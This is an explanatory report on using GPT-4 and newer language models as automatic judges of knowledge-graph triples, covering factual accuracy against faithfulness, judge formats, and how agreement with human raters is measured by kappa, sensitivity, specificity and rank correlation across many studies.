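# GPT-4 as an automatic judge of knowledge-graph quality: reliability, bias and validation against human raters

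## Knowledge graphs and the idea of a model that judges them

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things. Each fact is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Santiago, capital of, Chile). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a program can follow links from Santiago to Chile and on to Chile's neighbours without parsing prose. Researchers still argue over the definition. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) broadly define one as a graph of data meant to convey knowledge of the real world, with nodes that represent entities and edges that represent relations between them. The phrase goes back at least to 1972 but became popular after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, is a well-known public example, and companies such as Amazon and Bloomberg keep private ones.

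People write some triples by hand, but many more come from an extractor, a program or language model that reads documents and writes out the facts it finds. Extractors make mistakes. *TripleGrader* (2026), which presents a web platform for checking triples by hand, mentions two common ones: triples that still contain a bare pronoun, and relations that the source text never states. These errors carry over to any search or question-answering system that reads the graph, so the triples need checking. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly used a judge for this, meaning a language model instructed to assess a triple, a graph or an answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was the obvious early candidate.

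The triple (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, football) is wrong, because the Ducks play ice hockey. In *KGValidator*, Boylan, Mangla and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to check statements of the same form. A person who follows the sport would spot the error immediately, and someone who doesn't could look it up in a minute. But at a minute per triple, checking a graph with millions of triples by hand is impractical.

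### What "good" can mean

Hogan and colleagues define the quality of a graph as its fitness for purpose, so there is no single thing to measure. *Knowledge Graphs Quality Assessment in the Era of LLMs* (Huaman, 2026) lists 24 dimensions of quality. Some, such as whether the graph comes with a licence, are unrelated to the content of the triples. Six qualities matter most for a judge that reads triples.

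| Quality | The question | A failure, in a graph about the Ducks |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Is the triple true of the world? | The team's sport is football |
| Faithfulness | Does the source text support the triple? | The text gives only a match result, but the triple names the sport |
| Specificity | Is it clear exactly what the triple is about? | The subject is "the team" |
| Relevance | Does the triple bear on the main theme of the text, or on the purpose of the graph? | An article on the club's finances yields a triple about the colour of the seats |
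| Coverage | Does the graph hold the facts that it should? | The text names the sport and the arena, and the graph has only the arena |
| Schema fit | Does the triple obey the graph's rules about what may stand where? | The object of "team plays sport" is California |

A knowledge graph's schema lists the kinds of things and relations that the graph may contain, and which kinds each relation may connect. An ordinary program can enforce much of it. In *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Sarin, Singh and Mehta (2026) used fixed rules to check every node and edge of a graph built from company filings. They reserved a language model, GPT-5.5, for questions that rules handle badly, such as whether the text supports a relation or whether two names refer to the same company.

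The football triple is false, but it would pass the rules because it is specific and has a sport where the rules require one. Hogan and colleagues give a similar case. Chile's National Congress sits in Valparaíso, so an extractor could easily produce the well-formed but false triple that Valparaíso is the country's capital. Such errors are a greater concern now that language models write so many triples, because, as Huaman points out, a statement can look well-formed and still be a hallucination.

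Factual accuracy and faithfulness to the source text are the two qualities that people most often confuse, but a triple can have either one without the other. Suppose the full source text is "The Anaheim Ducks won at home on Saturday" and the extractor produces (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, ice hockey). The triple is true but unfaithful, because the text doesn't name the sport and the extractor must have filled it in from elsewhere. Now suppose a news item mistakenly calls the Ducks "Anaheim's football team" and the extractor produces (Anaheim Ducks, team plays sport, football). That triple is false but faithful, so a judge of factual accuracy should reject it and a judge of faithfulness should accept it. Which judge a graph's owner needs depends on how the graph will be used. An auditor who has to trace each figure back to a filing needs faithfulness, even if the filing contains a mistake,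 while someone writing a quiz needs factual accuracy.

Faithfulness can be harder for a language model to judge, because it has already learned facts about hockey teams in training. The judge prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) therefore instructs the judge to mark a triple as hallucinated if only outside knowledge supports it, so the ice hockey triple above would fail. Human raters need the same warning. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026), which tested a method for adding triples to a graph, instructed raters to rely only on the cited passage. This rule mattered most for passages from literature, where a rater might recognise the book.

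Papers use inconsistent terms for these measures, which makes their results harder to compare. Sarin and colleagues use "factual accuracy" for what this report calls faithfulness. Their score combines the share of nodes that the source documents support, with a weight of 0.4, and the share of edges that they support, with a weight of 0.6. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025), which used GPT-4.1 as the judge, defines "relevance" as the triples containing nothing that the sentence doesn't support, which is also faithfulness. *FinReflectKG* (Dimino, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses "relevance" for a triple's bearing on the main theme of a passage, and "precision" for specificity, although "precision" already has a different meaning in statistics. Two papers can therefore both report 90% relevance but have measured different things, and readers can tell only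 by checking the wording of the prompts.

A single overall score can also hide a trade-off between faithfulness and coverage. Dimino and colleagues compared three ways of extracting triples from the annual reports of large American companies, using three models as judges: Qwen3-235B-A22B, gpt-oss-120B and Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5. Extraction in one pass scored 85.1 for faithfulness and 58.8 for coverage. When one model extracted the triples and a second one tidied them, coverage rose to 66.3, but faithfulness fell to 75.9. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a missing fact is compared with an unsupported one. A third method, in which the extractor revised its own output in a loop, scored 84.8 for faithfulness and 74.3 for coverage. Dimino and colleagues present this as a trade-off too, though losing 0.3 points of faithfulness looks like a very small loss for a gain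 of 15.5 points in coverage.

### What the judge is asked, and what it looks at

The simplest approach is to ask the model for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a triple is correct. Dimino and colleagues asked for a 1 or a 0 on each triple and told the judges to return 0 whenever they were uncertain. These verdicts are easy to add up, and if the judge is reliable, the share of triples it accepts is an estimate of the whole graph's quality.

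A score on a scale can give partial credit to triples that are partly right. If the extractor had written "hockey" for the Ducks' sport, many readers would accept it, but in much of the world the word means a game played on grass. *TripleGrader* has human raters grade cases like this on a scale such as 0 to 10. A scale can also be used to rate a whole graph. In *Coherence by Construction* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each read a plain-text summary, at most 120 lines long, of a graph about cyberattacks and rated it from 1 to 5 for plausibility, coherence and realism. None of these ratings measures whether the attack took place. That suits a study of synthetic graphs, but it means a high score is not evidence of factual accuracy.

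Verdicts and scores are both single-item judgements, in which the judge evaluates one candidate alone. In a pairwise judgement, it compares two candidates and picks the better one. Comparing the football triple with the ice hockey triple is easier than judging either alone, because the contrast shows which word matters. However, the result is only a ranking. If the two candidates were football and basketball, the judge could still pick a winner even though both triples would be wrong. Pairwise judgement also scales poorly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) explains for chatbots that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten extractors, for example, make 45 pairs. Scores avoid this problem, but they are likely to shift more than pairwise choices do when the judge model changes.

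Whatever the form of the request, the judge may assess either the triples themselves or answers that another model produced with the graph's help. Such answers usually come from GraphRAG, in which a language model retrieves material from a knowledge graph and then uses it to answer a question. Judging the answers is attractive because users see them, but it tests the graph only indirectly. If a GraphRAG system is asked which sport the Ducks play, it may retrieve the football triple and answer "football", which exposes the bad triple. But the model may also disregard the triple and answer "ice hockey" from its training, so the answer is right even though the graph is wrong. The retrieval step may also miss a correct triple that is in the graph.

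Sarin and colleagues measured both, with GPT-5.5 as the judge each time. It found source support for 97% of the graph, by the weighted measure above, and marked 123 of 150 answers (82%) to questions about company filings as correct. The two figures are compatible because a graph can be faithful in what it contains and still lack the fact that a question needs. Some wrong answers also come from faulty retrieval or arithmetic. A score for triples therefore can't stand in for a score for answers, or the reverse.

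### Why people turned to GPT-4

Before model judges, the standard way to measure a graph's factual accuracy was to have people check a sample of its triples and to estimate the share that were true. Much of the research aimed to reduce the human work this required. *KGEval* (2016) sent selected facts to crowd workers and used the logical connections between facts to infer whether others were correct, so that each human answer settled more than one triple. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes another method, which is to sample triples in clusters that share a subject. A rater who has just looked up the Anaheim Ducks to check their sport can check their arena with little extra work.

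These methods reduce the cost of evaluation, but a person still has to check every triple in the sample, and in fields such as finance that person has to be an expert. The cheaper alternative was to compare the extractor's output word for word with a list of correct triples. Dimino and colleagues note that this is brittle because it penalises correct triples that differ from the list only in their wording. For example, a mismatch between "plays" and "team plays sport" would count as an error. People wanted an automatic method that could judge meaning as an expert does, but at the low cost of running a program.

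In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues seemed to show that GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, against 50% for random choice. With ties counted, the figures were 66% for GPT-4 and a human, 63% for two humans and 33% for random choice. The paper summarized this as "over 80% agreement", the same level as between humans, which gave people with unchecked model output a reason to try GPT-4 as a judge.

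This result is dated in that stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. It also never covered triples, and there are good reasons not to extend it to them. The raters chose which chatbot answer they preferred, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this single preference combined accuracy, relevance and creativity. A triple has no tone or helpfulness to like, and a judge that shares people's taste in prose may still be poor at spotting one false word.

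In the same paper, however, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer misled it. When GPT-4 first worked out its own solution and then received it as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. Twenty trials is a small sample, but a later test gave a similar result. On *JudgeBench* (2024), which consists of pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, a judge built on GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored about 57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

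In the MT-Bench data, GPT-4's agreement with humans also depended on how different the candidates were, rising from 70% for chatbots of similar strength to nearly 100% for badly mismatched ones. A false triple often closely resembles the true one, for example by naming football instead of ice hockey. A judge of triples usually sees one candidate at a time, but this is perhaps less of a worry, since GPT-4's scores for single answers, once converted into comparisons, also matched the human choices 85% of the time when ties were left out. However, a judge of triples has to answer a different question from a judge of chatbots.

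The remedy is to run the comparison again on triples. *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* compared its judge's ratings of 100 triples with the majority verdict of three people with research experience in knowledge graphs. The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.765 for whether a triple was correct according to the cited text and 0.781 for whether at least one cited passage gave direct evidence for it. This substantial agreement supports using DeepSeek-V4-Pro on similar triples, but it is not evidence for using GPT-4.

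## What it means for a judge to agree with human raters

Agreement with human raters, repeatability and correctness are different properties, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's kappa of 0.765 measures only its agreement with human raters. The model and the raters could have made the same mistakes, and the model could give different verdicts if it judged the same items again.

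Repeatability, meaning the same verdict on the same input, is the easiest to achieve. A program that accepts every triple is perfectly repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. The most repeatable, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, but its kappa with the correct labels on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Some of its repeated verdicts reflected a preference for answers in a particular position. An accurate judge can also be less repeatable. If a judge classifies 90% of triples correctly but makes its errors at random in each run, two runs will match on only about 82% of triples.

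Graders may agree because they have all misread a guideline in the same way, so, as *TripleGrader* points out, a high kappa doesn't show that a triple is true. A judge may also disagree with the labels because the labels are wrong. In *Evaluating Class Membership Relations in Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, Allen and Groth (2024) asked GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) whether things belonged to classes, for example whether a certain man was a Romanian rugby international. They compared its answers with Wikidata, where the kappa was 0.660, and with CaLiGraph, a graph that software extracts from Wikipedia, where it was 0.788. One of them then reviewed all 213 disagreements. The graphs were at fault in 40.9% of them, GPT-4's reasoning was at fault in 30.0%, and in the rest the description given to GPT-4 lacked the necessary information. These labels came from graphs rather than a panel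 of raters, but raters make mistakes too. The review didn't cover cases where GPT-4 and the graph agreed, so it could not find mistakes they shared.

### Percent agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRID*, report it for a system that extracts graphs from articles about cyberattacks. Their judge was GPT-5.4 mini, and it had two tasks. For "precision" items it decided whether an extracted triple was supported by the article or matched a triple in a human-made reference graph. For "recall" items it went the other way and decided whether the extracted graph had captured a given triple from the reference graph. Three people reviewed 378 of these decisions, with the judge's verdict in front of them, which may have raised agreement.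 Huang and colleagues give the results as percentages, and for the 191 precision items these counts reproduce them:

| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 92 | 13 | 105 |
| Judge rejects | 24 | 62 | 86 |
| Total | 116 | 75 | 191 |

The two sides agreed on 92 + 62 = 154 items, or 80.6%. Some of that would happen by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

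$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains how to calculate p_e from how often each rater gives each verdict. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 55% of the items and the humans accepted 61%. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept or both reject an item with probability (0.55 × 0.61) + (0.45 × 0.39) = 0.511. Kappa is therefore (0.806 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511), or about 0.60, which means the judge's agreement with the humans was about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

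On the 187 recall items, the judge and the human both accepted 33 and both rejected 138, the judge alone accepted 9, and the human alone accepted 7. That is 91.4% agreement and a kappa of about 0.75. Both kappas are calculated here from the counts. The gap between 80.6% and 91.4% is partly due to chance, because the right answer for most recall items was "no", and chance agreement was already 66%. Huang and colleagues' headline figure of 86.0% pools the two tasks, so it is not the agreement rate for either one.

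Kappa treats a wrongly accepted triple and a wrongly rejected one as equally bad. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two errors separately: sensitivity is the share of correct triples that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect triples that it rejects. If the human verdicts count as the truth, GPT-5.4 mini had a sensitivity of 79% (92 of 116) and a specificity of 83% (62 of 75) on precision items. It wrongly rejected 24 triples and wrongly accepted 13, so it scored the precision of the extracted graphs about six percentage points lower than the humans did. On recall items, its 9 wrong acceptances and 7 wrong rejections almost cancelled out, and it accepted 42 items where the humans accepted 40. A judge whose errors cancel out like this gives a good estimate of the overall score but is less useful for finding which triples to fix.

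### When most triples are correct

Percent agreement can be misleading when most of a graph's triples are correct. Suppose that 91% of the triples are correct and that human raters label every triple correctly. A judge that accepts every triple agrees with the humans 91% of the time. Chance agreement is also 91%, so kappa is 0. The judge's sensitivity is 100% because it accepts every correct triple, but its specificity is 0% because it also accepts every incorrect one.

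A much better judge, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, agrees with the humans only 90% of the time. Anyone who picked a judge by percent agreement would choose the useless one. Kappa ranks the two correctly, but it has a problem of its own, which shows up when the same 90/90 judge reads graphs of different quality:

| Judge | Share of triples correct | Percent agreement | Kappa | Mean of sensitivity and specificity |
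|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 91% | 91% | 0 | 50% |
| 90/90 | 50% | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 90/90 | 91% | 90% | 0.57 | 90% |
| 90/90 | 99% | 90% | 0.14 | 90% |

The judge tells right from wrong equally well in the last three rows, but its kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.14, so kappas from two studies aren't comparable unless the graphs had similar error rates.

F1, a popular score, shares the weakness of percent agreement. It combines a judge's sensitivity with the share of its accepted triples that are correct, and leaves out correctly rejected triples. In *MedKGent*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two PhD-level experts to check 2,767 triples extracted from medical abstracts. Measured against the experts, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 both reached an F1 of about 95%. But the experts accepted a little over 86% of the triples, and on a graph that is 86% correct, a judge that accepts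 everything gets an F1 of 92%. The kappas were more modest, above 0.6 for most pairs of raters, human or machine, and slightly below for the rest.

*SAC-KG* (2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 20 volunteers who knew about knowledge graphs and rice, using 100 texts and the triples extracted from them. GPT-4 accepted 95% of the triples the volunteers judged correct, and 91% of the triples it accepted were correct by their verdicts. F1 was 0.928 and kappa was above 0.6. If kappa was between 0.60 and 0.65, these figures imply that roughly four in five triples were correct and that GPT-4 rejected only 60% to 66% of the wrong ones. So despite its high F1, GPT-4 probably accepted about a third or more of the wrong triples, which a judge is mainly there to catch.

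Correcting for chance also makes GPT-4's MT-Bench results look less impressive, though perhaps not by as much as Norman and colleagues suggest. When they ran MT-Bench with later judges, GPT-4o agreed with humans 83% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.45. Ties probably account for most of the gap, because the 83% leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they take to be about a third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). But 83% agreement with chance at a third would give a kappa of about 0.75.

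Kappa can be very low even when raters usually give the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts gave the same label 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067 because nearly all of the labels were "correct". The two figures imply that each expert rejected about 4% of the items and that any two of them rarely rejected the same ones. The low kappa therefore reflects real disagreement about where the errors were, although the experts agreed that the material was good overall. It doesn't show that they were guessing.

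*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that people choosing a judge should use the mean of sensitivity and specificity (the last column of the table above) instead of percent agreement or kappa, because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. This is a good argument for a test set with planted errors, but a weaker one when the "true" labels are one annotator's opinions, because the question is then whether two fallible raters agree. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, next to kappa, takes no extra effort and shows readers what kind of mistake the judge makes.

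### Scores on a scale

If raters grade triples from 0 to 10, ordinary kappa is too strict, because it treats grades of 9 and 8 as a complete disagreement, the same as grades of 9 and 2. The usual remedy is a weighted kappa. *TripleGrader* squares the difference between two grades and divides it by 100, so the penalty is 0.01 for grades of 9 and 8 and 0.49 for grades of 9 and 2.

Researchers also use rank correlation, which compares only the order in which raters place the items. Spearman's version ranks the items by each rater's grades and then correlates the ranks. Kendall's takes the number of pairs of items that the raters put in the same order, subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Both range from −1 to 1. Suppose a human grades four triples 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge grades them 7, 8, 9 and 10. The order is identical, so both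 correlations are 1, even though the judge gave a 7 to a triple that the human gave a 2. If the judge's grades for the middle two triples were swapped, Spearman's correlation would be 0.8 and Kendall's 0.67.

A high rank correlation is therefore good evidence that a judge can rank triples or extractors, but it doesn't justify a cutoff such as "keep everything above 6". *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses correlation only as a first filter for this reason. Of the 54 judges it tested, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, and 27 of those passed the next test, which compared their kappas with those of human raters.

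### Human–human agreement as the yardstick

GPT-4.1 was among the judges that passed in *Judge's Verdict*, with a kappa of 0.792. Perfect agreement would be 1, but the human raters averaged only 0.801 with one another. When two careful people give opposite verdicts on an item, no judge can match both, so a judge's agreement with humans means little unless we know how much the humans agree with each other.

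Human raters often don't agree closely on triples. In *Open Information Extraction on Scientific Text* (2018), at least five people judged whether each triple followed from its sentence. They agreed 76% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles any number of raters, was 0.44. The task itself was difficult. Some of the difficult triples contained pronouns, which left raters unsure who "him" was.

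The comparison is easy to make when several people label the same triples. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators and Gemini-2.5-flash decide whether quoted evidence supported each of 1,000 triples about climate science. They drew the sample before any filtering, so it included triples that their system would later discard.

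| Comparison | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 94.6–96.0% | 0.616–0.689 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash with one annotator | 95.0–96.2% | 0.640–0.700 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash with the annotators' majority | 97.7% | 0.798 |

On this task, Gemini-2.5-flash agreed with each annotator about as much as the annotators agreed with each other, which is the most one could reasonably ask. Its agreement with the majority vote was higher, at 0.798, but a majority vote removes individual annotators' errors, so almost any competent rater will agree with it more than with a single person. Comparing 0.798 with the annotators' agreement with each other (0.616–0.689) would therefore wrongly make the judge look better than the humans.

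Papers often describe their kappas in words, but not consistently. Zhang and colleagues call anything above 0.6 "substantial", while Allen and Groth call GPT-4's 0.660 "moderate". The level of agreement between human raters is more informative than either adjective. Huang and colleagues don't report it for GRID, so it is hard to tell whether a kappa of 0.60 is poor or close to the highest that could be expected. The reviewers may have applied different standards. On precision items from one set of articles, one reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4 mini every time and another only 62.5% of the time, though these subsets were probably tiny.

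Human raters can agree too little with each other to serve as a standard for a judge. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) asked people to label what had become of scientific questions, and their labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.17, even with ordered decision procedures and worked examples. A judge that matched this would be as good as a human and still worthless, because the labels depend mostly on who assigns them. Two leading models from different companies agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.60. But they may share biases, so agreement between two model judges can't replace a comparison with people.

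### Disagreements about words

Raters can agree on the facts and still label a triple differently because they understand a word differently. An American rater will accept (Dallas Cowboys, team plays sport, football), while a British rater who reads "football" as soccer will reject it, although both know which game the team plays. Philosophers call this a metalinguistic disagreement, one about what a word means or how people should use it. It counts as an ordinary disagreement in kappa, and if the American's label is the reference, the British rater's label counts as an error.

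Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, looked for disagreements between language models and Wikidata that were about the meaning of words. They gave nine models 250 Wikidata triples, each with the opening text of a related Wikipedia article, and asked for a verdict with reasons. GPT-4o then read the reasons and decided whether the dispute was about meaning. Claude 3 Haiku rejected the triple stating that Mary II followed James II of England, on the grounds that replacing a deposed king was different from following him. It also rejected the triple stating that chocolate is made from sugar, because it took "made from" to cover only the main ingredient.

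The share of triples in which GPT-4o found disputes of this kind ranged from 4% for its own verdicts to 26% for those of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview) rejected 33 of the 250 triples, and 16 of those rejections were apparently about meaning. These rates are rough because no human checked GPT-4o's classifications, and Allen and Groth acknowledge that some of the cases may be hallucinations or misreadings of the text. The chocolate example could well be one, since the article did mention that people add sugar to make sweet chocolate.

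Even so, the distinction affects how to address a low kappa. If the judge has a fact wrong, supplying the correct one in its prompt may help. If it applies a relation differently from the raters, more facts won't change its verdict, and it is better to define the relation for both. For example, instructions stating that "football" includes the American game would settle the Cowboys triple for both the judge and the British rater.

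## Judging whether a triple says what its source text says

A judge of faithfulness receives a passage and a triple and decides whether the passage supports the triple. Suppose the passage is "The Ducks beat the Kings at Honda Center on Saturday. They have now won five games in a row", and an extractor produces four triples from it:

| Triple | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (Ducks, defeated, Kings) | Accept | The first sentence states it |
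| (Ducks, have won, five games in a row) | Accept | "They" means the Ducks |
| (Kings, defeated, Ducks) | Reject | The subject and object are the wrong way round |
| (Ducks, have home arena, Honda Center) | Reject | It is true, but the passage mentions only one game there |

To reach these verdicts, the judge has to identify what each name and pronoun refers to, find the words that connect the subject to the object, and check that those words express the triple's relation in the same direction. For the last triple, it also has to ignore anything it learned about Honda Center in training.

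The relation in a triple also has to match the strength of the text's claim. In *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a medical text that links a protein to better results for patients. The faulty triple is (Protein X, cured, Patient). The text mentions both the protein and the patients, but a link to better results is a much weaker claim than a cure.

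It isn't always clear whether a triple restates its passage or adds to it. If the extractor had written "Los Angeles Kings", most people would accept the triple, even though the passage doesn't name the city. Studies differ in how strictly a triple must match its source. Acharya and colleagues, who built the climate-science graph, counted a triple as supported even if the reader had to resolve a pronoun or an implicit reference. In *Supporting System Testing with a Multi-Agent LLM-based Framework for Knowledge Graph Extraction*, Pan, Dadkhah and colleagues (2026) wanted the extractor to copy the wording of technical manuals exactly, and their judge flagged stray spaces. The same model could do well under one of these rules and badly under the other.

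The judge also needs the right part of the text. Acharya and colleagues had their extractor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supply a quotation with each triple. An ordinary program searched the paper for the quotation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether it supported the triple. This kept the cost of judging 27,900 triples to about $3, compared with about $400 for the extraction.

The search is necessary because a judge that sees only a quotation can't tell whether the extractor made it up. The program removed 1,014 triples because it couldn't find their quotations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had rated 835 of them correct. Some of the quotations may have been genuine but garbled when software converted the papers to plain text. Even so, a program should do this search rather than a language model.

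### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

The evidence on GPT-4 itself comes from *SAC-KG*, where its kappa with 20 human volunteers was above 0.6 but it probably accepted at least a third of the wrong triples. Five of the volunteers had PhDs, seven were doctoral candidates and eight were master's students. When they marked a triple as incorrect, they also gave a reason, such as inconsistency with the text or bad formatting. GPT-4 could therefore have read a text exactly as they did and still disagreed with them about the format. The volunteers also knew about rice, so some of them may have relied on that knowledge as well as on the text. The comparison suggests that GPT-4 was a usable but lenient judge of triples about rice, though it doesn't show how well GPT-4 judged faithfulness alone.

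Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) ran a similar test of GPT-4o in *ThinkEval*, which studies whether a language model still reveals a fact after someone has edited the model to replace it. To map what a model knew, they asked it questions, extracted triples from its answers and had people remove the bad ones. They then tried GPT-4o in place of the people. It accepted 71 of the 83 triples that people considered valid, a sensitivity of 86%. It also accepted 10 that they considered invalid, so 88% of the triples it accepted were valid by their judgment.

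These figures leave out the number of invalid triples that GPT-4o rejected, so its specificity is unknown. If there were 20 invalid triples in total, it caught half of them, but if there were 100, it caught 90%. Rejecting one valid triple can also break several chains of facts that depend on it. The human-checked graph contained 133 paths from the starting subject to the target object, while GPT-4o's version had 109 correct ones. GPT-4o had rejected 14% of the valid triples, and its graph had 18% fewer correct paths.

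ThinkEval tests factual accuracy more than faithfulness, because people checked the triples against known facts and not against the answers they came from. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in the study, answered that the guitarist Don Rich belonged to the Jordanaires, when his band was the Buckaroos. A triple that repeated this mistake would be faithful to the answer, but the human checkers would have to remove it.

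### Yes-or-no verdicts from newer models

Three studies from 2026 asked newer models for yes-or-no verdicts and compared them with people's. In the climate study, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. It matched their majority vote on 97.7% of the 1,000 triples, or all but 23, with a kappa of 0.798. Together, these figures imply that the majority rejected about 60 triples. If half of the 23 disagreements were wrong acceptances, the model caught about four in five of the triples the majority rejected, and if all of them were, it caught about two-thirds.

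The human labels also support Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for the finished graph. The model had filtered the triples itself and then judged 98.96% of the remaining ones correct, so its score could easily have been too high. Of the 1,000 hand-labelled triples, 631 had passed every filter, and the human majority accepted 625 of those (99.0%).

The filters discarded the other 369 triples, of which perhaps 55 were wrong. Most of this loss was unrelated to faithfulness. Of the triples that broke the schema's rules across all the papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 93.4% correct according to the text. For example, one paper reports that the climate model MRI-CGCM3 produces a certain wind variable. The triple for this was faithful, but the program removed it because the schema allows only a component of a model to produce a variable.

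*Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* gave its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a harder reading task, because many of the triples combined information from several passages. In the novel *Voodoo Planet*, for example, one passage describes a swamp and others describe a fight, and a reader must combine them to extract (khatkan swamp, location of, final confrontation with lumbrilo). The judge rated about 84% of a sample of 4,000 triples as correct according to the source and about 82% as supported by the cited passages. Its kappas with human raters were both just under 0.8, which is good for this kind of material.

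Those raters had written the paper themselves, though, so they knew what their method was meant to find and had an interest in its success. If both they and the judge accepted doubtful triples, the kappas would be higher than with outside raters.

Pan and colleagues used GPT-5 both to extract information from 50 Huawei manuals for Ethernet switches and to judge the result. From each manual, GPT-5 extracted the overview of the steps and the detailed procedure with its commands, and matched the steps in the overview to the parts of the procedure that carry them out. As the judge, it applied seven yes-or-no rules to each task, such as whether the extraction had put every command in the right field. Two of the researchers applied the same rules by hand to all 50 manuals.

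GPT-5's kappa with the two authors was 0.80 for the overview, 0.76 for the matching and 0.72 for the procedure, clearly below the authors' kappa of 0.90 to 0.96 with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash had lower kappas with individual climate annotators, but it matched the agreement among those annotators.

Many of GPT-5's mistakes were false alarms. It sometimes flagged the asterisks around a command as missing when the extractor had copied them, or flagged spelling errors that didn't exist. In the procedure task, only two of the disagreements were real extraction errors that GPT-5 had missed. Pan and colleagues interpret much of the disagreement as strictness, which is fair where GPT-5 rejected a loosely related step, but not where it flagged an error that wasn't there.

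False alarms don't let bad triples into the graph, but they can lower the score, and in this system a score below 0.9 triggered another model call, which rewrote the extraction prompt and started again. That happened for five manuals in the matching task, and many of the errors reported for those manuals were probably false alarms. One manual's score fell from 0.88 to 0.79 after the first rewrite, because the new extraction contained new errors, and reached 1.00 only after a second. A program that compared the strings exactly would have prevented the false alarms about copying.

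### Scores from 1 to 5, for the parts and the whole

The weakest results come from Regino, Zagatti and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Semantic Evaluation of RDF Triples*. (RDF is a standard format for triples.) They took 300 Portuguese sentences about products on Brazilian shopping sites, each with a triple that software had extracted from it. The judges gave four scores from 1 to 5, for the subject, the relation, the object and the triple as a whole. There were six models, and each judged every triple twice, once with instructions only ("zero-shot") and once with two worked examples added ("few-shot"). These are the Spearman correlations with the human scores for whole triples:

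| Judge | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.372 | 0.435 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.480 | 0.443 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.057 | 0.426 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.358 | 0.396 |
| Sabiazinho 3 | 0.467 | 0.421 |
| Sabiá 3.1 | 0.375 | 0.491 |

The examples raised the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.44, but nearly three-quarters of the gain came from Qwen 2.5 7B, which was almost useless without them. Two of the other five models did slightly worse with examples. With only 300 triples, differences of about 0.05 could easily be due to chance. Qwen seems to have needed the examples to do the task, but it is unclear how much they helped the other models.

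The highest correlation in the study was 0.560, for Qwen 2.5 32B's zero-shot scores for subjects. It looks like a fluke, because the same model's correlation for subjects fell to 0.252 when the prompt included examples, and no other set-up got above 0.333.

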